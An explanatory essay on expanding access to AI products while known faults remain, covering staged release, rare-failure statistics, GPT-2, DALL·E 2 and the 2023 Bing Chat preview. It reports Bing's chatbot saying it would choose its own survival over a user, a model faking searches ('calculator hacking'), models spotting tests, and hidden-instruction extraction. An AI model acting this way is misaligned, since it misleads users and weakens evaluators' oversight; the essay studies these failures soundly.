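# Widening access to an AI product while known problems remain

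## What a limited release can show, and what it costs to wait

AI companies often give a new product to a small group of people before they offer it to everyone. Since 2019 they have done this with language models, chatbots, image generators, search features and agents that operate a web browser. A limited preview is a release to a restricted group, with a warning that the product is unfinished. Its users usually find faults, some serious enough that the company has to consider access as well as repairs. Widening access means opening the product to more people, countries, organisations or uses. A known problem is a fault the company had evidence of before it widened access.

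A company with a known problem has roughly five options:

- widen access as planned and repair the live product
- widen with extra safeguards, meaning measures that reduce harm, such as refusal training, filters, usage limits or monitoring
- hold access where it is until the repair is ready
- narrow access by removing some users, features or uses
- withdraw the product, or put an earlier version back in its place (a rollback)

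Companies mix these. One can open a product to a new country and cut a feature on the same day.

Narrowing access offers the most options. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the ways a developer can restrict a model that it runs on its own servers. The developer can block particular users or allow only approved ones, cap the number of users or of prompts per hour, reset each session after a set number of messages, filter outputs, or forbid high-stakes uses. More drastic options are removing the model from the market and a moratorium until independent reviewers approve its return. Almost none of these measures work once people have downloaded the model itself.

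An AI product is easiest to withdraw early, before many users depend on it, and widening access makes later withdrawal harder. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled the demo of Galactica, a language model, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few users depended on either by then. Once customers have built a model into their own software, a shutdown can break that software and send them to a competitor, and in some industries it could cause deaths.

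### Stages, and ways to widen without a new stage

A company usually releases an AI product first to its own employees, then to selected testers, some of whom try to make it misbehave. It then opens a waitlist and admits people at a pace it sets. An open preview follows, in which anybody can sign up but the product still carries a warning label. At general availability, anyone eligible can use the product without being selected. Many products skip a stage. A staged release is a plan to go through such steps with time between them to look for problems. A company that admits people as fast as its servers allow isn't following such a plan, even if its user numbers grow at the same rate as they would in a staged release.

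Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts systems into six levels by how much of them outsiders can access: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Developers are meant to use the time between stages to lower risk, for example by watching for malicious users and studying harms. Solaiman found no standard length for that time and no clear standard for when a system is safe enough for the broad public, and estimated that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A leak can also disrupt the plan. Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

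Access can widen a lot while the official release stage stays the same. A company can launch in a new country, move a feature from the paid tier to the free one, switch it on by default, or add abilities such as browsing or sending email. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (whether something is available) from access (whether people can in practice use it). It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (including interfaces and limits by age or country) and utility (including languages, types of input and the length of text a model can handle). A better chat window brings in people who could not have used the bare model, including malicious people with little technical skill. Supporting a new language brings in users in places where the company may have few people able to monitor use.

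*Deployment Corrections* describes an invented scenario in which a small change in access leads to misuse. After a long safe period, a company raises the number of prompts each customer may send per hour, without admitting any new customers. Hobbyists had been trying to run the model as an autonomous agent, but the old limit kept stopping their agents a few minutes into each hour. Under the new limit the agents work, and some customers use them for a political destabilisation campaign.

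### The waitlist as an informal evaluation

A team that runs a waitlist learns things from complaints, logs and screenshots that in-house tests miss, partly because tests are recognisable as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. This distortion mostly goes away in a preview because users bring their own messy questions.

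A waitlist, though, lacks most of what an evaluation needs. Nobody has fixed the sample size or decided when observation ends, and there is usually no set failure rate that would block the next step. The users aren't representative either. People who join a queue for an unfinished chatbot are enthusiasts, reporters and people who want to break it, and the company then picks among them for its own reasons (Microsoft moved people up the queue for its Bing chatbot if they made its products their defaults). A team can watch such a group for six weeks and collect forty alarming conversations without having a baseline to compare them with.

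Web companies had worked out a more disciplined version years earlier. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn raises a new feature from 1% of traffic through 5%, 10% and 25% to 50%. Before the release starts, the owner of each measure, such as revenue, states how much damage is tolerable. An algorithm then estimates the risk of the next step from the size of the effect so far, the share of users the feature touches and the share of traffic it would get. Every day it recommends moving to the next step, stopping or waiting. Daily checks with an ordinary statistical test would inflate the error rate, because each check adds another chance of error, so LinkedIn uses a sequential test that allows for repeated checks. For the early steps it accepts up to a 20% chance of passing a feature that is too risky and a 1% chance of blocking one that is fine. LinkedIn justifies this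 imbalance by its ability to spot bad features quickly. If the test reaches no decision in seven days, the feature moves to the next step.

Xu and colleagues replayed this procedure on 484 past experiments, and it would have stopped 29% of them before they reached half of all traffic. They also make a good case against keeping a release small for long. If a feature cut revenue by 1%, LinkedIn couldn't detect the drop in two weeks at 10% of traffic. Two days at 50% would reveal it and lose less money. Results from a single day, however, over-represent heavy users. The argument for expanding quickly applies only partly to AI products. It works for averages like revenue, which a bigger sample can measure precisely within days, but the chatbot faults that worry people are often rare, and often nobody has defined a measure for them yet.

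The OpenAI work comes closer to a designed test for AI. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model wrote the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded real traffic the same way. For GPT-5.4, they registered their hypotheses before release and froze the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although the final forecasts used an improvement made after launch.

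Across several GPT-5 releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The error is serious, but the team could measure it because it had written down a forecast first. Most waitlists don't allow that kind of measurement.

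They also found that, for the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Still, a failure rate from the first two weeks of a preview seems to be only a rough guide to the rate three months later.

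### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction p of uses, and that each use is independent of the others. One use passes without the fault with probability 1 − p, and n uses all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 100,000, the probability is about 9.5% after 10,000 uses and over 99.99% after a million. The last column of the table below assumes a product with 100 million uses a day.

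| The fault occurs once in | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 uses | Chance of seeing it in 1 million uses | Failures per day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses | over 99.99% | practically certain | 100,000 |
| 100,000 uses | 9.5% | over 99.99% | 1,000 |
| 10 million uses | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10 |

A preview with 10,000 conversations is thus good at finding common faults, but it will probably miss one that would affect a thousand people each day after launch. The limit in the bottom row also applies to designed tests. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

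The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no failures have been seen. If n uses produce no failure, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so for small p, p ≈ 3/n. This "rule of three" is standard in drug safety, where, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant suffered. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 30,000 failures daily.

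Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody notices the first failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who meet a claim of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Williams and colleagues accounted for missed failures by assuming that their audit would catch a new kind of misbehaviour only if it turned up at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the lowest rate they could rule out was about 1 in 35,000, or 20/n, which is nearly seven times the rate given by the rule of three.

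The other weak point is the assumption that trials are independent, which usually fails in a limited preview because the same people come back and tend to do the same things. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) reports no treatment-related harm in 10,249 treatments of 2,424 young children. If every treatment counts as independent, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.035%. If a child who tolerates the varnish once will always tolerate it, repeat treatments add no information, and the bound rises to 0.148%. The gap can be much larger in an AI preview. Suppose 200 testers have 50 conversations each, and each tester sticks to one kind of task. That makes 10,000 conversations, but if each tester's conversations all go the same way, the effective sample size is 200 and the bound is 1.5%, or up to 1.5 million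 failures a day at the scale above.

Failures also cluster after launch in ways a preview can't reproduce. One user posts a prompt that breaks the product, and the next day thousands of people try it. The company may also change the product halfway through the preview, so the problem-free conversations from the first week came from an older version.

Testers can learn more from a small sample than how many failures it contains. A model may look safe in a small beta test and then fail among billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by asking the model each question many times and recording how often it gives a bad answer. This rate is near zero for most questions and higher for a few. Those few account for most of the risk, since the chance of at least one failure across n questions is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1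 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the rate for question i. After a suitable transformation, the highest rates lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest and extend it to larger sets of questions.

Jones and colleagues tried this on machine-written attempts to get instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That's useful, and far better than reading "no failures" as zero. But the method assumes that later questions resemble the earlier ones, and people who deliberately attack the product will make sure theirs don't. The largest jump tested was also only about a thousandfold, while going from 10,000 preview conversations to 100 million a day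 is a ten-thousandfold jump. Finding rare faults before release remains hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that search for a given model's rare bad outputs, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until some bad outputs turn up, then training a copy of the model to produce more like them.

### Pricing the wait

Holding back wider access also deprives the people still in the queue of whatever help the product would have given them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Their example is a model that refuses virology questions, which might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and people who work on diseases.

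A small model with invented numbers illustrates what the choice between widening access and pausing depends on. A product has N₀ users now and would have N₁ after widening. Engineers need w weeks to fix a known fault if access stays the same, and d extra weeks if access widens first. Each user gains a benefit worth b per week. The fault causes r incidents per user per week before the fix and r′ after it, and each incident does harm worth h.

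If the company pauses, N₀ users run the faulty version for w weeks, and then N₁ users run the repaired one for the remaining d weeks. If it widens at once, N₁ users run the faulty version for all w + d weeks. After that the two paths are identical. Subtracting one total from the other, pausing wins when

N₁·d·(r − r′)·h > (N₁ − N₀)·w·(b − r·h)

The left side is the extra harm the slip causes, and the right side is the net benefit people miss while they wait in the queue.

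Suppose a product has 10,000 users now and would have 1,000,000 after widening access. Each user gets $1 of benefit a week, and a known fault affects 1 in 10,000 users each week. A fix would take four weeks and reduce that rate to 1 in 100,000. If each incident costs $2,000, waiting for the fix costs the people in the queue about $3.2 million in net benefit. Widening now avoids that loss, but each week it delays the fix costs $180,000, so waiting is better only if the delay would exceed about 17.6 weeks. At $5,000 per incident, the break-even delay drops to 4.4 weeks. At $20,000, the unfixed product does $2 of harm for every $1 of benefit, so waiting is better even if widening wouldn't delay the fix.

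The number of users hardly affects the break-even point once N₁ is much larger than N₀, because it multiplies both sides. The break-even point depends mainly on the harm per incident and the slip, d. A company that promises to fix the fault just as fast after launch is claiming that d is about zero. If that's true and the product does more good than harm on average, widening access is always better under the model. But the fix may take longer after launch, because the same engineers also have to deal with outages and new features, and no launch date depends on the repair. The fix could also plausibly come sooner, which would make d negative. A million users would produce about 100 incidents a week where 10,000 produce one, and engineers with 100 examples may find the cause faster. A dated record of how long the company's earlier fixes took, before and after launch, would help settle which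 is more likely.

The model treats the incident rate r as known, but a limited preview rarely measures it precisely. With the numbers above, the company would expect about one incident a week. Suppose it watches for one week and sees exactly one. The 95% confidence interval then includes rates as high as 4.7 in 10,000, at which the break-even slip falls from 17.6 weeks to about a day and a half (still at $2,000 per incident). It also includes rates so low that the fix would hardly matter. The decision can therefore change within the preview's margin of error, which is a reason to collect a few more weeks of data before widening access, even when the best estimate favours widening.

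Irreversible harm doesn't fit the model either. It adds up dollars, so enough good weeks can always offset a bad one, but nobody can undo a death or take back stolen data. Two papers fill other gaps with more elaborate models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) counts a loss for each year of delay and discounts later harms and benefits. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds an adversary who gets the newest AI model whenever the public does, and compares a public release with one that goes to defenders first.

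The calculation also sets the harm, h, against the benefit, b, as if the same people received both. That is roughly right when a chatbot gives its user a wrong answer. It is wrong for the deepfake apps that Solaiman and colleagues describe, which people built on image generators and used to make sexual images of others, including minors, without their consent. The people in those images never joined a waitlist or saw a preview label, and they get none of b. Under this calculation, a benefit worth a dollar a week to each of a million users could still outweigh the harm to one of them.

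## GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL·E 2: conditions set before access widened, 2019 to 2022

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an AI lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. GPT-2 had been trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages, and it continued whatever text a user gave it. On familiar topics it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI instead released one with 124 million (a figure it first gave as 117 million). *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that OpenAI feared but had no record of yet: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing.

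OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. In February it committed only to discussing the strategy publicly again in six months. In May it announced a plan to release larger versions in steps, which MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes as a revision of its earlier stance. OpenAI's later accounts, however, describe the release as staged from the start.

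### Four sizes in nine months

| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| 355 million | May | Much lower misuse risk than the full model; many others could already train something similar |
| 774 million | August | Minimal evidence of misuse; useful applications; lessons from research partners |
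| 1.5 billion | November | Barely more convincing to readers than the 774 million version; no strong evidence of misuse; a complete test case for other developers |

For the May step, OpenAI also listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, how soon others would replicate the work, and how much demand existed for good uses. It didn't say how much each factor counted.

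In May OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions, including the full model, privately with partners while the public received the smaller ones. Four institutions eventually took part. Under the standard agreement, a partner reported to OpenAI every four weeks and sent it any manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors needn't fear losing access if they share unflattering results.

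### What the studies found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sets out the evidence that OpenAI and its partners had gathered. The result that most supported the final release came from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, who measured how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, each continuing the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, and nobody picked the best stories. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was.

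On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the 355 million version averaged 6.07, the 774 million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. One reader noticed that a story from the smallest of the three described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

OpenAI said these scores made it "more inclined" to release the full model, because that model was only slightly more convincing than the one already public. The difference between the two wasn't statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. One weakness of comparing each new model with the last public one is that the baseline rises with every release.

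The rise between the 355-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter models was more than three times as large, and OpenAI had already released the larger of those two in August, two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up these results. If a developer compares each version only with the previous one, every step can look small even as the model goes from weak to strong.

Before OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August, 72% of one group in a Cornell study had judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the post announcing the release, OpenAI said that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

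The most worrying finding came from the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism. Its researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They prompted each model with "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The responses mostly matched the ideology of the training text and used its vocabulary. GROVER, a detector from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, was also much worse at detecting text from these models than text from GPT-2 without the extra training. It still labelled nearly all human writing correctly, so a few flagged posts from one account would be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

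OpenAI's own detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the samples were human. At that accuracy, most flags would be false if machine-written posts were rare. Suppose 1% of a million posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine-written posts. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five flags in six would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine flags in ten would be correct. OpenAI had said in August that a working system probably needed 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. In November it said that 95% was too low for the detector to work alone, and that platforms would also need human judgment and data about accounts and posting patterns.

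OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2 produced evidence in favour of release. Staff watched forums and websites with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw people discussing misuse of the model, mostly after the publicity in February, but the discussion had declined by mid-May and the people involved showed little technical skill. Staff found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and only a few explicit plans for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues admit that they could see little of what state-backed groups were doing, though they thought these groups were the most likely to have the means and motive. Staff also couldn't observe how people would misuse the full version, because OpenAI hadn't released it.

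OpenAI also tested for bias. GPT-2 tended to describe criminals as male and to associate God with Christianity, and the two largest versions differed significantly only in how they handled other languages and scripts. OpenAI described the biases in a model card, a short public document about the model's limits, but didn't delay the release because of them. When OpenAI released the full model, the other two partners were still working, the University of Oregon on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on detection.

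In August OpenAI had said that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to release the full model, without saying how serious either would have to be. Middlebury's finding didn't change the plan. Widespread misuse probably would have delayed the release, since Solaiman and colleagues write that real cases would affect the timing. It's harder to think of a laboratory result that would have done so. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was continuing with its plan to give the field an example of a full staged release. Outsiders also expected the full release. On 24 October, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) predicted it "any day now".

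### The objections in 2019

Many researchers thought the February announcement was a bid for attention. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, called it a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. The researcher Matt Gardner complained, in a post quoted by The Next Web, that journalists had seen the large model and no researchers he knew of had. OpenAI's main reply was that somebody had to start the discussion before the stakes rose. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pointed to social media companies that hadn't considered their effect on democracy, according to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). Jack Clark, the lab's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. These replies gave a reason for the caution but didn't address Gardner's complaint about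 who got to see the model.

A second objection was that secrecy harmed open research. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, where restricting access is the only protection, from deceptive ones such as Photoshop, which lose much of their power once everyone knows about them. Zhang put GPT-2 in the second group and wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date if it insisted on a delay. OpenAI never set a firm date, though by August it was saying "a few months". It responded to the research objection with the partnerships and a public set of about 250,000 sample outputs per model and setting.

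The objection that others could replicate GPT-2 held up best. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), a founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that training a copy would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000. He thought withholding the model would give a couple of months of useful warning but wouldn't stop a foreign government, and he was undecided about release. In August two master's students at Brown University trained a 1.5 billion parameter copy with about $50,000 of computing and published its weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that defenders needed such models to detect fake text. Persuasion did work once. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced a replication and then kept it private after talking with OpenAI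 and others.

OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could replicate GPT-2, and claimed only to be delaying this. The Brown copy appeared about six months later. It is less clear whether anyone used that time to prepare for large-scale misuse, because no such misuse was visible. Clark later compared the problem to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes that remark, and by then training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20. The episode remained contentious, and Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, had accused the company of rewriting its safety history.

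### From model sizes to user numbers

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers instead of handing out the model as it had with GPT-2. Approved developers could send it text through a programming interface, which is one of the middle levels on Solaiman's gradient of release. OpenAI could now widen access by admitting more people to the same model, and it could monitor what they did and cut off their access.

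Applicants filled in a form about their background and reasons, and OpenAI admitted them in batches from a queue of tens of thousands, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, VentureBeat reports. OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021, so the list had probably served most of its purpose by then. Anyone in a supported country could now sign up and experiment immediately, but OpenAI still reviewed developers' applications before they went live.

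OpenAI (2021) said that progress with safeguards had made wider access possible. It cited models that followed instructions better, tools for more truthful answers, a free content filter and monitoring for misuse. It also admitted that its system couldn't reliably tell harmful adult content from acceptable uses, so it banned all adult content. Banning it was a fairly good way to widen access while the problem remained, because the company removed the use it couldn't police. But it published no error rate for the filter and no count of misuse alongside the announcement, so outsiders couldn't judge how much the safeguards had improved.

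DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, went through the same process much faster. According to OpenAI's (2022) timeline, 200 artists, researchers and trusted users got access in April 2022, and the company admitted 1,000 people a week from May. In July it began charging, which it said "enabled onboarding over 1 million users". At the May rate, admitting a million people would have taken 19 years, so the July step was by far the largest in proportion. It came while the waitlist still existed.

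When the waitlist ended in September, DALL·E 2 had more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million images a day. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited lessons from real use, which had led to filters that better rejected sexual, violent and other banned content, and to new ways to detect and stop misuse. It named no unsolved problems and didn't mention bias in the generated images, an obvious candidate after the GPT-2 tests. By 3 November the service had more than 3 million users and 4 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

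On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed the board about openly releasing a language model of roughly GPT-3's ability "before Stability or someone else does". Altman thought this would discourage rivals from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email, which Willison (2026) quotes from the court case Musk v. Altman, shows that OpenAI's leadership considered competitive reasons for release that the public announcements left out. It doesn't concern DALL·E 2 and can't show why that product's waitlist ended.

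OpenAI published a reason each time it widened access, which was new and let critics like Zhang and Howard dispute its reasoning. It gave less evidence for those reasons as the number of users grew, moving from survey scores and detector tests for GPT-2 to general statements about better safeguards for DALL·E 2. OpenAI did not say beforehand in any of the three cases what result would be good enough, something companies later tried to do in written frameworks. The 99.9% detection accuracy it mentioned in August 2019 came closest to a threshold, but OpenAI never made it a condition of release, and three months later it released the full GPT-2 with a detector that reached 95%.

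## Bing Chat: from waitlist to open preview, 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of Bing, its search engine, with a chatbot built on a model from OpenAI. Users could get written answers with citations alongside the usual links, or hold a conversation. Microsoft argued that people needed this because, by its estimate, half of the world's 10 billion daily searches went unanswered. It said the same day that it would extend the preview to millions of people within weeks and bring it to phones soon. It tied neither step to a test result, and it announced both before the preview had produced any evidence.

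More than a million people joined the waitlist in the first 48 hours, according to Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president.

### Who got in first

People on the waitlist could move up by making Microsoft's Edge browser and Bing search engine the defaults on their computer and by installing the Bing app on their phone, so Microsoft didn't admit people at random or strictly in order of arrival. This was a sensible way to promote those products, but it made the waitlist harder to use as an evaluation.

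The main problem was that the usage figures became harder to interpret. Someone who has just made Bing their default search engine will run more Bing searches whether or not the new features are any good. Microsoft's review of the first week began by reporting increased engagement, including with traditional search results. After a month, Mehdi, in *The New Bing and Edge*, credited the new mobile features with a sixfold rise in daily users on phones. Some of those people had presumably installed the app to shorten their wait, but the published figures don't show how many.

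The effect on finding faults is less clear. Bing's best-known fault appeared mostly in long conversations, and people who change their settings to reach a chatbot sooner are probably also more willing to talk to it for two hours. The waitlist may therefore have exposed the fault faster than a random sample of Bing users would have, but it was a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary users would encounter it. A random 1% of Bing's traffic, the kind of first step LinkedIn uses, would have given a better estimate.

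### The Sydney transcripts

Within days, users were posting conversations that had gone badly wrong. In one, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and scolded the user who disagreed. When Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who had published the chatbot's hidden instructions, asked what it knew and thought about him, it described him as a threat. In another exchange, it wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

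The most famous transcript came from Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name, and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine. It also told Roose that it loved him and claimed that he was not happily married. The Times put the story on its front page. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) described Microsoft and OpenAI as racing to reassure the public.

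Microsoft published its first-week review, *The new Bing & Edge*, on 15 February. By then it was testing with what it called a select set of people in more than 169 countries. Microsoft acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. It suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend".

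Microsoft introduced both explanations with "we believe", and they call for different fixes. Shorter sessions should help if length confuses the model, but if the model mirrors its user's tone, a hostile user could still get a hostile reply within a few turns. Length doesn't easily explain von Hagen's first exchange, which was short. The chatbot had searched the web for him and found his posts about its instructions, so text from the search results may also have triggered its response.

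The review said most users wouldn't encounter the problem because it took a lot of prompting. It also reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. That rating covered search and answers, where the fault didn't appear, and Microsoft gave no equivalent figure for chat. A good average rating is also weak evidence about a rare fault, since one threatening reply in a thousand would hardly change it.

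Microsoft's planned accuracy improvements were mostly aimed at factual errors. The company intended to quadruple the source material the model received for factual questions, such as those about figures in financial reports. *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023), Microsoft's paper on its safeguards, calls a response "grounded" if information in the model's sources, such as search results, supports its statements. More grounding should reduce invented facts, but how it would stop a chatbot from professing love is less clear, since that reply doesn't come from a mistake about a source.

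### What the caps hid and what Microsoft changed

On 17 February, ten days after launch, Microsoft limited each user to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. In the announcement, part of its *The new Bing & Edge* series, Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

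The session cap was a safeguard that restricted only long conversations. It was quick and easy to introduce, but it didn't change the underlying model. If a model misbehaves mostly after the fifteenth question and nobody can ask a sixth, complaints will fall whether or not engineers have fixed anything. The daily cap is harder to connect to the fault, because each new session gives the model a fresh context. It may have limited how long people could keep trying to provoke the chatbot.

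Microsoft began raising the caps four days later.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No cap | No cap |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |

In its post on the first increase, Microsoft said that users wanted longer chats back and that it was working on "the best way to do this responsibly". For the 8 March increase, Digital Trends (2023) quotes Mehdi as saying that engineers were "making steady progress with quality of experience". Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023) reported the next increase in the week Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) records the rise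 to 20 turns.

By mid-March, users could again reach the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began, and ten days later they could go past it. Whether this was reasonable depends on what had changed in the model or the software around it, and there were some real changes. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, engineers introduced a tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's text, the search results and its own earlier replies. The tagging system fits the first suspected cause fairly well, because longer conversations put more of all three kinds of text in the model's input, and a model that confuses them might treat its own strange reply as something to continue. gHacks took the increase to eight turns as a sign that the tagging worked, but warned that some replies might still irritate users.

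Microsoft also let users choose between creative, balanced and precise replies, which it presented as a way to give them control over the chat's behaviour. It added a counter showing how many turns remained. The tone setting may have reduced unexpected replies for people who chose "precise", but it was not a test of either suspected cause.

Microsoft did not publish how often replies went wrong at the fifth, tenth and fifteenth turn, before and after tagging. A sharp drop in the failure rate at the fifteenth turn would have been good evidence of a repair. Microsoft may well have had these numbers, but it gave the public only the new caps and a general statement about progress.

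### From a million users to everyone

Microsoft kept expanding the preview while the caps were tight. On 22 February its *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023) reported that more than a million people had come off the waitlist. That day the company also released the chatbot on phones, added voice input and introduced a version for Skype, its calling and messaging service, which had more than 36 million daily users.

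The Skype version widened access beyond the approved testers, because one approved person could add Bing to a group conversation and everyone in the group would see its replies. Some of those people had presumably never joined the waitlist or agreed to test anything. The announcement warned of one known fault, trouble connecting on slow networks, but didn't mention the problem with long chats. It repeated the 71% rating from the previous week.

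Microsoft began approving people on the Bing Chat waitlist much faster in late February. By mid-March, many people who signed up got access almost immediately, but Microsoft still called the product a limited preview and didn't formally move it to open preview until about seven weeks later.

Microsoft dropped the waitlist on 4 May, letting anyone with a Microsoft account sign in, and renamed the stage an open preview. Microsoft (2023) attributed its readiness to "tremendous customer adoption, engagement and feedback". It added saved chat history and richer image and video answers, and said outside developers would be able to build on Bing. It also said that learning from real-world testing was critical to its ability to "expand the experience to more users". But Microsoft gave no target that the chatbot had met, and adoption shows demand for the product, which was already fairly clear.

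### What people had reported before launch

Microsoft had been testing earlier versions of the chatbot well before 2023. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* summarises a history by The Verge that traces the Sydney tests back to 2021. Semafor reported Microsoft as saying that it began testing earlier models in India in late 2020. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reports tests in India and Indonesia in November 2022.

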